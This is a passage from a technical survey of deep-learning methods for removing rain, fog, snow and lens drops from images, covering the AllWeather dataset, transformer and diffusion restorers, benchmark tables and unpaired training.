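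TransWeather adapts to the weather through learned vectors called weather queries. The decoder compares them with the encoder's features and uses the result to guide the restoration. The queries have no weather labels, but in the paper's examples some respond to fog across the whole image, others respond to scattered rain streaks, and both groups respond when rain and fog occur together. These examples cover only eight of the 512 queries and three images.

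It isn't clear how much the queries help. In an ablation (a test that adds or removes one component at a time), they raised PSNR on images with lens drops from 32.4 to 34.6 dB. But in the same paper's main results, the complete network scores only 28.8 dB on that test set, below All-in-One's 31.1 dB. TransWeather's clearest advantage over All-in-One was on rain with fog, where it scored 28.0 dB against 24.7 dB. *Multi-Weather Image Restoration via Histogram-Based Transformer Feature Enhancement* (2024) argues that TransWeather neglects information from the image as a whole and so does less well on large-scale degradation.

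### The AllWeather training set

All-in-One and TransWeather learned from the same three collections of weather pairs:

- **Snow100K** has 100,000 synthetic snow images, each with its snow-free original. Its test images come in three groups by flake size: small, medium and large.
- **Outdoor-Rain** has 9,000 training images with simulated rain streaks and fog together. Its formula lays the fog over the streaks, so it wrongly fades even those close to the lens.
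- **RainDrop** has 1,119 pairs of real photographs, with and without drops sticking to the glass in front of the camera.

*TransWeather* combined images from Snow100K, Outdoor-Rain and RainDrop into a set it named "All-Weather". The set, now usually written AllWeather, became a common basis for comparison, and the diffusion-based restoration model WeatherDiff was also trained on it. Papers usually give its size as 18,069 samples, but the counts listed in *TransWeather* (9,000 from Snow100K, 9,000 from Outdoor-Rain and 1,069 from RainDrop) add up to 19,069, so it is safer to count the files when reproducing a result.

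Raindrop images make up only about 6% of that list. To train All-in-One, Li and colleagues had rotated, cropped and otherwise altered the RainDrop pairs until each collection supplied 9,000 images per training round. This difference may partly explain why TransWeather did worse than All-in-One at removing raindrops.

A more serious gap for road use is that none of AllWeather's three collections covers fog alone. The fog always comes with rain streaks, so a restorer trained on this set gets no examples of plain daytime fog. The snow formula leaves out the veil of heavy snowfall. Flakes drawn on a photograph also don't whiten the road, and simulated rain streaks don't wet it or splash off it. *TransWeather* reports that its network did poorly on some real images of intense rain, where streaks differ in size and strength from the simulated ones, and that no method it tested removed the splashes.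 Newer collections such as *WeatherBench* (2025) therefore use real weather.

### Why kinds of weather interfere in training

A network trained on several kinds of weather uses the same parameters for tasks that can require opposite changes to them. Fog removal has to amplify faint differences in brightness, while rain removal has to suppress thin bright lines. When a filter responds to a faint vertical line, the network should strengthen the line if it is a lamp post in fog and erase it if it is a streak of rain. The network can do both only if other features indicate which kind of weather is present.

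In training, this conflict appears in the gradients, which give the direction in which each loss rises fastest. Let g_r be the gradient of the loss on rain images and g_f the gradient on fog images. The optimizer moves the shared parameters a small step η against the sum of the two. To a first approximation, the rain loss then changes by

ΔL_r = −η · (‖g_r‖² + g_r · g_f)

If the rain and fog gradients, g_r and g_f, point in similar directions, their dot product g_r · g_f is positive and training on fog also helps with rain. If the product is negative, training on fog undoes some of the progress on rain. With ‖g_r‖² = 1 and g_r · g_f = −0.5, the rain loss falls half as fast as it would without fog images, and with g_r · g_f = −1.5 it rises.

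In *Learning Multiple Adverse Weather Removal via Two-stage Knowledge Learning and Multi-contrastive Regularization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured how much mixed training lowers performance, though they did not measure the gradients. They trained three copies of a network called MPRNet on 5,000 images each, one on haze, one on rain and one on snow, and a fourth copy on all 15,000 images. The fourth copy scored 1.9 dB lower on haze and snow, and 2.2 dB lower on rain, than the copies trained on each alone. One possible explanation is that a network of that size is too small to learn all three tasks.

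Their method addresses All-in-One's growth in size by using one network of fixed size, the student, and giving it more guidance than ordinary mixed training does. The researchers first train three teacher networks, one per kind of weather. For 125 rounds, the student then learns to imitate the output and internal features of whichever teacher matches the image, because a teacher's imperfect restoration is an easier target than the true clear image. It then trains for another 125 rounds on the true clear images, without the teachers.

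Small extra networks translate the student's and teacher's features into a common form before comparing them. Used alone, these networks made the result worse, probably because they could reduce the difference by discarding information. The researchers fixed this by requiring that the original features be recoverable from the translated ones. Another loss pushes the student's output away from weather-degraded images.

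This training raised the average PSNR over the three kinds of weather to 32.8 dB, from 29.3 dB with ordinary mixed training of the underlying network, which is similar to a fog remover called MSBDN. On haze, the student reached 34.0 dB, slightly above the 33.8 dB of an MSBDN trained on haze alone. A network of roughly this size can therefore remove all three kinds of weather well, and much of the quality lost in mixed training is due to the training method.

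### Progress on AllWeather

*Robust Adverse Weather Removal via Spectral-based Spatial Grouping* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSGformer, which sorts the positions in an image into groups that look alike. Some earlier restorers filter an image by spatial frequency, which changes the whole image at once, although raindrops and snowflakes affect scattered places. SSGformer extracts edges with a classical edge filter and broad structure with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate an image by a few simple patterns. It computes a mask from these and groups positions with similar mask values. Attention then works within each group and between that group and the one most similar to it, so the network can restore a patch of road under a snowflake using information from similar road elsewhere.

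Jeong and colleagues compared these PSNR scores, in dB, for networks trained on AllWeather:

| Restorer | Rain with fog | Snow | Lens drops | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-One | 24.71 | 28.33 | 31.12 | 28.05 |
| TransWeather | 28.83 | 29.31 | 30.17 | 29.44 |
| Two-stage learning | 29.27 | 30.22 | 31.81 | 30.43 |
| Restormer | 30.03 | 30.36 | 32.18 | 30.86 |
| Histoformer | 32.08 | 32.16 | 33.06 | 32.43 |
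| SSGformer | 32.43 | 32.22 | 33.24 | 32.63 |

Restormer is a general restoration network, yet it beats the three weather-specific designs from 2020–2022. Some of the progress therefore comes from better network design in general. In SSGformer, the grouping and the edge and structure features together added only 0.3 dB to a standard transformer.

SSGformer's lead over TransWeather also shrinks on real weather. It was 3.2 dB on AllWeather but 0.2 dB on WeatherStream, a collection of real rain, fog and snow, where SSGformer averaged 24.8 dB and TransWeather 24.6 dB.

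Scores from different papers are hard to compare even on the same test images. On Outdoor-Rain's test set, *TransWeather* reports 21.9 dB for MPRNet, while Jeong and colleagues report 28.0 dB. That 6.1 dB gap is larger than the difference between TransWeather's and SSGformer's scores, so a fair comparison needs one team to run all the restorers with the same scoring code.

### Separating kinds of weather with adapters

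*Learning Weather General and Weather Specific Features for Image Restoration* (2023) combined parameters shared by all weather with parameters for each type. *CFANet* (Xue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to images that contain several kinds of weather at once. A system that picks a single weather label is unsuitable for such images.

CFANet first estimates three weights between 0 and 1, for rain, haze and snow. The weights are independent, so two can be high together. Each block of the network then adds this correction to its features u:

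A(u) = A_common(u) + w_rain · A_rain(u) + w_haze · A_haze(u) + w_snow · A_snow(u)

The same weights also control how much each weather adapter learns from an image. The gradient that reaches the rain adapter is multiplied by w_rain, so a snow image with w_rain = 0.02 hardly changes that adapter. Updates from different kinds of weather can still conflict in the common adapter and the rest of the network, which learn from every image. CFANet is trained with weather labels to estimate the weights, and another loss pushes the parameters of the three weather adapters to differ. A final step makes small corrections to the colours.

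Together, the weights and adapters improved PSNR by 1.4 dB on rain, 0.5 dB on haze and 0.4 dB on snow. Some of that gain may come from the extra parameters. Xue and colleagues also show that the adapters' parameters became less similar, but the added loss directly trains for this. Two adapters can also do the same job with dissimilar parameters if they hold the same filters in a different order. Xue and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, did not measure the gradients, so reduced conflict is a plausible but untested explanation for the gain.

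CFANet trained on Snow100K, large sets of rain and haze images, and CDD-11, a set of simulated single and mixed degradations. It did not train on AllWeather. Its results on simulated weather were:

| Test set | CFANet PSNR (dB) | CFANet SSIM | Best other PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain100H, heavy rain | 27.36 | 0.858 | 26.83 (StarIR) |
| Rain100L, light rain | 35.98 | 0.972 | 35.68 (StarIR) |
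| SOTS-Outdoor, haze | 31.25 | 0.984 | 30.95 (DiffUIR) |
| Snow100K, large flakes | 31.10 | 0.919 | 30.81 (StarIR) |
| Snow100K, medium flakes | 35.16 | 0.959 | 34.54 (StarIR) |
| Snow100K, small flakes | 36.49 | 0.965 | 36.10 (StarIR) |
| CDD-11, haze | 37.12 | 0.996 | 36.88 (WeatherRemover) |
| CDD-11, rain | 36.97 | 0.980 | 37.29 (UniRestore) |
| CDD-11, snow | 38.34 | 0.989 | 38.02 (UniRestore) |
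| CDD-11, haze and rain | 33.52 | 0.973 | 33.14 (UniRestore) |
| CDD-11, haze and snow | 33.24 | 0.978 | 32.72 (WeatherRemover) |

CFANet leads on every test but one, usually by less than 0.6 dB. Xue and colleagues call their setting "open-compositional", but they trained CFANet on CDD-11's training images, which probably included the same kinds of mixtures as those in the table. They haven't tested three kinds of weather at once, or any kind outside their three. CFANet has 28 million parameters and takes 98.5 milliseconds to process a 512 × 512 pixel image on an RTX 4080 Super graphics card.

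### CFANet's effect on recognition

Xue and colleagues also gave restored images to two unchanged recognizers that had not been trained on weather. They tested YOLOv8n, a small detector, on the real hazy photographs of RTTS, and SegFormer-B0, a small segmentation network, on the real foggy street scenes of Foggy Driving. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, recall is the share of real objects found, and mAP50 is mAP with a required box overlap of 0.5.

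| Restorer | RTTS precision (%) | RTTS recall (%) | RTTS mAP50 (%) | Foggy Driving mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.45 | 45.13 | 50.49 | 37.62 |
| DiffUIR | 66.84 | 45.24 | 50.78 | 41.09 |
| GridFormer | 66.28 | 46.19 | 51.81 | 41.27 |
| AdaIR | 67.28 | 47.15 | 52.93 | 41.30 |
| WeatherRemover | 66.09 | 43.83 | 49.14 | 38.67 |
| CFANet | 71.10 | 47.51 | 53.50 | 41.35 |

CFANet improved detection by 3.0 points and segmentation by 3.7. Most of the detection gain was in precision, and the detector still missed more than half of the objects. CFANet's segmentation lead over AdaIR was 0.05 points, too small to rank the two. GridFormer had a higher mean accuracy per class, another segmentation score, at 54.7% against CFANet's 54.1%. The comparison doesn't include a recognizer trained on bad-weather images.

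WeatherRemover lowered detection accuracy by 1.4 points but raised segmentation accuracy by 1.1. Its PSNR on simulated haze (30.0 dB) was only 0.25 dB below AdaIR's, but its mAP50 on RTTS was 3.8 points below AdaIR's. Quality scores that need no clear reference image can also be poor predictors of detection accuracy. DiffUIR ranked second of eight restorers on RTTS by one such score, MUSIQ, but improved detection by only 0.3 points.

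### How failed restorations look

Residual streaks and flakes are the easiest failure to spot. In Xue and colleagues' examples of dense rain and snow, some competing restoration methods left visible streaks or particles. A streak across the edge of a car can still break up the car's outline for a detector.

Texture is often flattened where the weather hides most of the scene. Those examples also show fine structures blurring in heavily degraded regions, as expected from a loss that rewards averages. The restored image can look clean but lack the detail needed to tell a pavement from a road.

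Deleting small parts of a scene is the most dangerous failure, because the output may still look natural. In examples from Jeong and colleagues, restoration models can mistake fine objects behind rain for rain, and a thin pole or railing is shaped much like a rain streak. SSGformer kept such objects better in the example shown, but its developers expect problems in scenes with complex backgrounds and few clear signs of weather.

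PSNR barely changes when a restorer erases a small object. If a restorer scores 30 dB on a frame of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels and then also erases a distant pedestrian who covers 250 pixels and differs from the background by 0.3, the score falls by only about 0.05 dB. A more sensitive check is to see what the restorer removes from clear images, which contain no weather. For rain and snow, subtracting the restored image from the input also helps. The difference should contain streaks or flakes, and a recognizable pole or leg in it means that the restorer has altered part of the scene.

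## Restoring an image with a diffusion model trained on weather pairs

When a snowflake covers part of a distant car, the hidden area could be a door handle or plain paint. A single-pass restorer averages these possibilities, which flattens texture.

A conditional diffusion restorer is a diffusion model trained on weather pairs. It receives the degraded image as an extra input at every denoising step and produces one of the possible restored images. Which one it produces depends on the starting noise.

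### Sampling one answer instead of averaging

In the earlier example, the pixel's true value is equally likely to be 0.2 (paint) or 0.6 (a reflection). A network that minimizes squared error predicts 0.4. A perfect sampler would return 0.2 in half of its runs and 0.6 in the other half, so its output would always look like paint or a reflection rather than a blend. But its expected squared error would be twice as large. If v is the variance of the possible true values, predicting their average gives an expected squared error of v, and a single sample gives 2v. Here v is 0.04, and the sampler's error is 0.08 because it is exactly right half the time and off by 0.4 the other half.

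A perfect sampler would have twice the squared error of a perfect averaging network, so its PSNR would be 3 dB lower even though its pictures look sharper.

The diffusion network trains on squared error too, yet its output needn't be blurred. At each step it averages only over the clear scenes that fit the current noisy image, and fewer scenes fit as the noise falls. Suppose the noisy image has the value √ᾱ_t · 0.6 at this pixel, which is what the brighter scene would give on average. The best estimate of the clear value is then

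x̂_0 = 0.2 + 0.4 / (1 + exp(−0.08 · ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)))

At ᾱ_t = 0.01, when the image is almost pure noise, the estimate is 0.40, the same blend as before. It rises to 0.47 at ᾱ_t = 0.9 and to 0.60 at ᾱ_t = 0.99. The model can determine large shapes earlier than this single pixel, because it can combine evidence from many noisy pixels.

A sampler that stopped at its first estimate would therefore return roughly the average. The number of sampling steps affects both how the picture looks and how long sampling takes.

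The randomness can help with testing. If someone restores one frame five times with different starting noise, an object that appears in only some of the results is a guess. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence that the object is real, since all five can share the same mistake.

### How WeatherDiff works

When Özdenizci and Legenstein built WeatherDiff in 2022, diffusion models were new to weather removal. One obstacle was that most generative networks work at a single fixed image size, while photographs vary in size. WeatherDiff therefore works on small square patches, which also lets it run on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

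Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a weather pair and cut the same randomly placed patch, 64 × 64 pixels, out of both images.
2. Choose a random noise level t and add that much Gaussian noise to the clear patch. The weather-degraded patch stays as it is.
3. Stack the two patches. Each has a red, a green and a blue channel, so the network receives six channels, along with the number t.
4. Train the network to predict the added noise, as in any diffusion model.

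Özdenizci and Legenstein trained WeatherDiff on AllWeather, and also trained separate copies of the network, one each for snow, rain with fog, and drops on the lens. They ran two million rounds of training, each on 256 patches from 16 images. The network receives no label for the type of weather in an image.

Restoring a whole photograph takes a different procedure, because the patches have to fit together:

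1. Fill an image of the photograph's full size with random noise.
2. Move a 64 × 64 window across it in steps of 16 pixels. At each position, cut out the noisy patch and the matching patch of the photograph, and let the network predict the noise.
3. At every pixel, average the predictions of all windows that cover it. Away from the borders, that is 16 windows.
4. Use the averaged prediction to move the whole image to the next lower noise level, with the deterministic update described earlier. Then return to step 2.

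Özdenizci and Legenstein reject the simpler method of restoring each patch separately and averaging the finished patches where they overlap, because the averaged patches no longer follow the distribution that the network learned. At the uncertain pixel on the car, one finished patch may have the value 0.2, while its neighbour, which covers a different part of the car, has 0.6. Their average is 0.4, so the blur returns.

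WeatherDiff averages as well. All the windows share one noisy image, so averaging their noise predictions amounts to averaging their estimates of the clear image. But WeatherDiff does this from the start, while the estimates are still vague and similar, perhaps 0.39 and 0.41 for the same pixel. Each update produces a single noisy image, so overlapping windows start the next step with the same values in the pixels they share. As the noise falls, these shared values push the estimates towards the same version of the scene, and by the last steps they should differ little. If the windows didn't overlap, they couldn't influence one another, and visible seams would appear at their edges.

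### What the patches cost

In a photograph of 640 × 432 pixels, the window has (640 − 64)/16 + 1 = 37 positions across and (432 − 64)/16 + 1 = 24 down, or 888 in total. Ten sampling steps therefore require 8,880 patch evaluations. Because the patches overlap, each step processes about 13 times as many pixels as the photograph contains.

Özdenizci and Legenstein measured 20.52 seconds for this case on an NVIDIA A40 graphics card, compared with 0.88 seconds for TransWeather. The diffusion model took about 23 times as long, at 2.3 milliseconds per patch. A street frame of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels has 7,625 window positions and would take about three minutes at the same speed.

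Three settings determine the cost, and someone who runs such a model has to choose them:

- **Spacing.** Özdenizci and Legenstein found that closer spacing improves quality slightly. A spacing of 32 pixels would cut the 888 windows to about 247, but each pixel would then get only four predictions instead of 16.
- **Patch size.** A larger patch shows more of the scene, which ought to help with fog, since its thickness is easier to judge from a wide view. The scores don't bear this out. With 128-pixel patches and 50 steps, WeatherDiff processes about six times as many pixels as with 64-pixel patches and 25 steps. It gained less than 0.1 dB on rain with fog and lost 0.5 dB on heavy snow and 1.1 dB on lens drops.
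- **Sampling steps.** Özdenizci and Legenstein used 10, 25 or 50 and note that tuning the number for each task sometimes gives better results.

The 20.52 seconds are for ten steps, but the best-known scores, for all weather with 64-pixel patches, come from 25 steps. If time grows in proportion to the number of steps, restoring each image at that setting takes about 51 seconds.

### WeatherDiff's scores in 2022

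These are the PSNR scores, in dB, that Özdenizci and Legenstein reported:

| Restorer | Steps | Rain with fog (Outdoor-Rain) | Heavy snow (Snow100K-L) | Lens drops (RainDrop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-One | 1 | 24.71 | 28.33 | 31.12 |
| TransWeather | 1 | 28.83 | 29.31 | 30.17 |
| WeatherDiff, 64-pixel patches | 25 | 29.64 | 30.09 | 30.71 |
| WeatherDiff, 128-pixel patches | 50 | 29.72 | 29.58 | 29.66 |
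| One diffusion model per weather, 64-pixel patches | 10 | 28.38 | 30.43 | 32.29 |

On rain with fog, WeatherDiff's PSNR was 0.8 dB higher than TransWeather's and 4.9 dB higher than All-in-One's. On images with drops on the lens, All-in-One had a higher PSNR than WeatherDiff but a lower SSIM (0.927 against 0.931). TransWeather's figures differ from those in its own paper because Özdenizci and Legenstein recalculated them from its published output. They calculated PSNR from brightness alone, so errors in colour don't affect it.

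As the last row shows, training on all kinds of weather together lowered the diffusion model's score by 0.3 dB on heavy snow and 1.6 dB on lens drops, but raised it by 1.3 dB on rain with fog. Özdenizci and Legenstein attribute the gain to a better general ability to generate backgrounds. The model for all weather also took 25 steps instead of ten, which may explain part of the gain.

Real photographs have no clear original to compare with, so the researchers scored how natural the restored images looked. WeatherDiff scored better than TransWeather on real snow and lens drops. In one snowy photograph, TransWeather deleted the side mirrors of two cars and WeatherDiff kept them, though TransWeather cleaned the area around one car better. In another, WeatherDiff filled in stones and leaves behind lens drops, while TransWeather smoothed such details away. The researchers accurately describe these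 additions as creative, because a convincing stone can raise the naturalness score even if no stone was there.

These scores all measure image quality. Özdenizci and Legenstein did not run a recognizer on the restored images, so the scores don't show whether WeatherDiff helps a recognizer. They say that WeatherDiff can only remove the kinds of weather it was trained on.

### LCDiff: a single-pass restorer followed by diffusion

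Most later diffusion restorers aim to leave less of the restoration to the diffusion model. LCDiff, introduced in *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (Fang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), is a good example because its ablations show how much the diffusion part contributes. It starts from the YCbCr colour format, which stores an image as one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (Cb and Cr). When the researchers swapped the brightness channels of clear and degraded images, a degraded image with clean brightness came close to the original, while a clean image with degraded brightness scored much worse.

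They conclude that weather damages brightness and leaves colour nearly intact, but fog must also weaken colour. Under the fog formula, grey fog adds equally to red, green and blue. This addition cancels out of the colour channels, but their values are still multiplied by the transmission t, so a red car at 100 m in the example fog keeps only 14% of its colour. The swap test shows that brightness errors contribute more to the PSNR loss than colour errors do, which justifies devoting most of the computation to brightness.

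LCDiff restores an image in two stages. The first is a single-pass restorer with separate networks for brightness and colour. NAFNet, an existing restoration network, handles brightness. A smaller network handles colour, using a Fourier transform to split it into broad areas and fine detail. Their combined outputs form a complete restored image, but textures may be distorted where the weather was heavy.

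In the second stage, a diffusion model repairs those textures. It starts from the first stage's result with noise added, and the restored brightness channel guides every denoising step. Because the first stage's result is close to a clear image, the model needs fewer steps than it would starting from pure noise.

The diffusion model also has an extra training loss, intended to balance broad structure against fine detail. It compares the current estimate with the clear image, separately for each, and weights the two parts by the noise level:

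L = ω_t · L_broad + (1 − ω_t) · L_fine, with ω_t = exp(−5t/T)

Fang and colleagues say that this loss emphasizes structure early and detail later. As printed, the formula does the opposite during restoration, which runs from t = T down to 0. At the noisiest step ω_t is 0.007, so nearly all the weight is on fine detail, and the weight shifts to broad structure only near the end. Averaged over all steps, detail gets about 80% of the weight. The loss may help simply because it penalizes errors in detail more strongly. Removing it lowered PSNR by only 0.1 to 0.3 dB.

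The two stages matter much more (PSNR in dB):

| Version | Snow | Rain with fog | Lens drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only (single-pass) | 31.42 | 29.80 | 30.01 |
| Diffusion only | 32.20 | 29.96 | 31.09 |
| Both stages | 34.66 | 31.74 | 31.99 |
| Complete LCDiff | 35.01 | 32.13 | 32.62 |

Each stage alone gives similar results on rain with fog, and the two together score almost 2 dB higher. Some of that gain could come from the extra network rather than from diffusion. Two stages have more parameters than one, and Fang and colleagues did not test a second single-pass network in place of the diffusion model.

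In a test of how much of the image needs diffusion, applying it to brightness alone took 0.46 seconds per image, and running separate diffusion models for brightness and colour took 1.16 seconds. The complete LCDiff took 0.61 seconds and scored higher than both.

LCDiff also led on DriveWeather, a set of 29,750 pairs of driving images with simulated weather that the same researchers assembled. It averaged 29.8 dB over seven conditions, against 28.6 dB for the next best. Restormer, one of the competitors, probably failed to train properly. It scored only 15.9 dB here and did badly even on overcast scenes, although it reached 31.6 dB on AllWeather in the same paper. Foggy scenes were the hardest for LCDiff, which scored 24.4 dB in dense fog and 22.5 dB in fog with rain. Fang and colleagues show failures in heavy fog where the distant background isn't restored, as the noise calculation for fog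 predicts.

### Fewer steps and smaller targets

*DA²Diff* (Xiong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the work, by building on DiffUIR, a diffusion restorer that starts from one tenth of the degraded image plus noise. It needs only three steps. At each step, the network predicts the difference between the degraded and the clear image, so it can remove the effects of the weather and keep what is already visible.

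DA²Diff adds two components. The first identifies the weather with CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors, with matching ones close together. Xiong and colleagues train three prompts, one each for rain, haze and snow, to lie as close as possible to images of that weather, instead of writing descriptions such as "a rainy image". During restoration, the system selects the prompt most similar to the current noisy image and uses it to strengthen or weaken the network's features.

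The second component consists of four small networks called experts. A router gives each expert a probability, and the system activates experts from most to least probable until their combined probability passes 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, one expert runs. If they are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, two run. This is meant to give images with complicated weather more computation.

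On images with drops on the lens, the prompts raised PSNR from 31.9 to 32.7 dB, and the experts added another 0.25 dB. Learning the prompts contributed little, since DA²Diff scored only 0.2 dB lower with ordinary written descriptions. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 activates more experts and so takes more computation, but it lowered PSNR by more than 0.5 dB. Selecting a single prompt also seems poorly suited to images that contain both rain and fog, although DA²Diff still outperformed DiffUIR on them by 0.7 dB.

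DHGM, from *Seeing Through the Rain* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), reduces the diffusion model's task the most. It removes rain and doubles the image's width and height at the same time, so that small objects such as distant cars cover more pixels. The paper appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026.

In the first phase of training, an encoder takes both the rainy image and the true clear one and compresses them into a single vector of 256 numbers, which a restoration network learns to use as a guide. In the second phase, a diffusion model learns to produce this vector in four steps from the rainy image alone, because there will be no clear image when the system is used. The restoration network then runs once to produce the restored image. One of its components smooths away rain while keeping edges, and another sharpens texture.

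The ablation on lens drops is informative about where diffusion helps:

| How the guide is made | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| No guide | 25.41 |
| Ordinary encoder, no diffusion | 25.63 |
| Diffusion over a grid of image features | 24.73 |
| Diffusion over the short vector | 26.05 |

Diffusion over the vector improved on the ordinary encoder by 0.4 dB, while diffusion over the larger feature grid did worse than using no guide. This may be because random variation in a summary as short as the vector does little damage, since the restoration network still takes the details from the photograph. The design also reduces the risk of invented objects, though they remain possible when a network doubles the resolution.

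DHGM has 10 million parameters and takes 0.16 seconds for a 720 × 480 pixel image on an RTX 4090. On simulated rain it scored 31.3 dB. Removing the rain with one network and then enlarging the image with another scored about 25 dB, and the reverse order scored about 27 dB. These scores aren't comparable with those on AllWeather because DHGM starts from images shrunk to half their original width and height.

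At the other extreme, *ReviveDiff* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses 300 steps. Its network combines a narrow view of each spot with a much wider one, and its training loss also compares edges and colour distributions with those of the clear image. On Rain100L, a set of images with light simulated rain, it reached 39.1 dB, 0.3 dB above the next best, though at least one competitor had a higher SSIM. Each pass over a 256 × 256 image takes about 74 billion multiplications and additions, so 300 steps take about 22 trillion. Huang and colleagues call ReviveDiff universal because the same design suits rain, smoke, darkness and underwater images. They adjusted the length of training to each kind of damage, so ReviveDiff isn't comparable with a model that uses a single set of parameters for all weather.

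### Diffusion against current single-pass networks

WeatherDiff is no longer competitive on image quality. On CDD-11, the set of single and mixed degradations on which CFANet trained, Fang and colleagues list it at 22.5 dB, last of eight restorers. WGWS-Net, a single-pass network from 2023, scored 27.0 dB. The newer diffusion models are much closer to the best single-pass networks. These are the PSNR scores on AllWeather's three test sets, in dB, with Jeong and colleagues' figures for the last two:

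| Restorer | Type | Rain with fog | Heavy snow | Lens drops | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherDiff | Diffusion | 29.64 | 30.09 | 30.71 | 30.15 |
| DA²Diff | Diffusion | 31.58 | 31.42 | 33.01 | 32.00 |
| LCDiff | Single-pass, then diffusion | 32.13 | 32.42 | 32.62 | 32.39 |
| Histoformer | Single-pass | 32.08 | 32.16 | 33.06 | 32.43 |
| SSGformer | Single-pass | 32.43 | 32.22 | 33.24 | 32.63 |

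On these figures, SSGformer, which is not a diffusion model, has the best mean and the best scores on rain with fog and on lens drops. The diffusion model LCDiff leads only on snow. The papers on DA²Diff and LCDiff both claim the best results on these test sets, at least in PSNR, but neither compares against Histoformer or SSGformer. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, the single-pass network MW-ConvNet had a higher SSIM than DA²Diff on rain with fog and on snow.

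The differences are too small for a firm ranking because the scores come from three papers. For WGWS-Net on rain with fog, Xiong and colleagues list 29.3 dB, while Fang and colleagues list 25.3 dB. That 4 dB gap is many times larger than SSGformer's lead over LCDiff.

PSNR can also score a true sampler up to 3 dB lower than an averaging network. This penalty is probably smaller for the newer diffusion models, which take only three steps or start from a nearly finished image. That leaves them little room to sample, so they probably behave much like averaging networks. The recognizer's accuracy would be a fairer test of what sampling adds, but the existing evidence is modest. In Xue and colleagues' test on real haze, DiffUIR, the model on which DA²Diff builds, helped the detector much less than the single-pass CFANet did.

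## Restoring images in weather the model was not trained on

Training WeatherDiff on several kinds of weather doesn't enable it to repair other kinds of image damage, such as the effects of poor lighting. Özdenizci and Legenstein say that the other multi-weather restoration models of the time had the same limitation.

A conditional restorer learns which marks belong to the weather and which to the scene only from its training pairs of weather-degraded and clean images. If none of the pairs contains snow, the restorer has no example linking white blobs to the weather. It may then leave the flakes in place, or treat them as something it has learned to remove, such as drops on the lens.

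Real photographs of a type of weather the model was trained on are an easier test. WeatherDiff scored better than TransWeather for naturalness on real snow photographs, but Özdenizci and Legenstein don't list a score for the unrestored photographs, so the comparison doesn't show that either model improved them.

Researchers have two main ways to handle weather for which they have no paired clear and bad-weather images. They can extend a restorer with real bad-weather images that lack a clear version. Or they can take a diffusion model trained only on clear images, add noise to the bad-weather photograph, and have the model remove the noise in the hope that this also removes the effects of the weather. The second method is a form of input adaptation, which means changing the test image to resemble the recognizer's training images while leaving the recognizer unchanged. It requires no bad-weather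 images for training, but it works much better on sensor noise than on fog.

### Real photographs without a clear version

Real pairs of images showing the same scene in bad and clear weather are scarce, and simulated weather often gets the shapes of raindrops or the density of fog wrong, according to *Pseudo-Label Guided Real-World Image De-weathering* (2025). WeatherStream instead takes both images from a live landscape camera at different times. Such pairs prepare a restorer for real weather better than synthetic ones do, but if the light changes or a car leaves between the two images, the training loss also penalizes the restorer for not reproducing that change.

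Bad-weather photographs without a clear version are much easier to collect. Semi-supervised training combines them with ordinary weather pairs, typically in these steps:

1. Train a restorer on weather pairs and make a copy of it. The copy is the teacher and the original is the student.
2. Let the teacher restore real bad-weather photographs.
3. Score the results with a quality measure that needs no clear reference image, and keep the best ones as pseudo-labels, which stand in for the missing clear images.
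4. Train the student on the weather pairs and on the real photographs with their pseudo-labels.
5. Move the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's, and repeat from step 2.

Training the student on the teacher's pseudo-labels can work because some of the teacher's errors vary from image to image, and the student averages them out. But the student can't correct an error the teacher makes every time. If the teacher always leaves a fifth of the fog on distant cars, the student learns to leave it too.

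The quality measure is another weak point because it can select attractive pseudo-labels that do little for a recognizer. On real haze, for example, DiffUIR scored high on MUSIQ but barely improved detection. The measure can also reject most of the restorations in the worst weather, where the restorer has the most to learn. *Learning from Failure* (2026) therefore tries to use unreliable predictions too.

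*Real-World Adverse Weather Image Restoration via Dual-Level Reinforcement Learning* trains restorers without pseudo-labels. The restorers first learn from HFLS-Weather, a detailed simulated dataset. Training then makes small random changes to the restorers and rewards the changes that raise an image-quality score on real photographs. This avoids copying a teacher's mistakes, but flaws in the score matter even more because the restorers are optimized directly for it.

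### Learning from unpaired images

Unpaired training uses one collection of clear images and another of bad-weather images, with no scene in common. The standard method, CycleGAN, trains two networks together. A network R removes the weather and a network W adds it. Discriminators check that the output of R looks like a real clear image and that the output of W looks like real bad weather. Another loss requires that a round trip lead back to the starting image:

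L_cycle = ‖W(R(y)) − y‖ + ‖R(W(x)) − x‖

Here y is a bad-weather image and x is a clear one. The loss is meant to stop R from producing a convincing image of a clear street that is unrelated to the street in the foggy image.

*Unsupervised Restoration of Weather-affected Images using Deep Gaussian Process-based CycleGAN* (2022) points out that many different mappings, including wrong ones, can satisfy a CycleGAN's requirements. For example, the restoration network R could turn every red car blue and every blue car red while it removes the fog, and the network W, which adds the fog again, could swap the colours back. The round trip would reproduce the original images perfectly, and both sets of generated images would look real. The paper addresses this with a statistical model that relates the features of restored images to those of real clear ones, which provides pseudo-labels for the features.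 In its tests, object detection worked better on images restored this way than on those restored by an ordinary CycleGAN.

Fog poses a separate problem because a street in light fog and the same street in dense fog should both become the same clear image, which does not show how much fog W should put back. R can reduce the cycle loss by leaving a faint trace of the fog in its output for W to use, so minimizing this loss favors incomplete restoration.

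One way to reduce this incentive is to describe the degradation separately. *Rethinking Real-world Image Deraining via An Unpaired Degradation-Conditioned Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced RainDiff, an early combination of diffusion and cycle consistency. RainDiff learns several kinds of rain degradation and conditions its diffusion model on them. It also drops the discriminators, since they can make training unstable. Diff-Dehazer, from *Exploiting Diffusion Prior for Real-World Image Dehazing with Unpaired Training*, keeps the CycleGAN structure but builds both mappings from a diffusion model that can already generate hazy and clear images.

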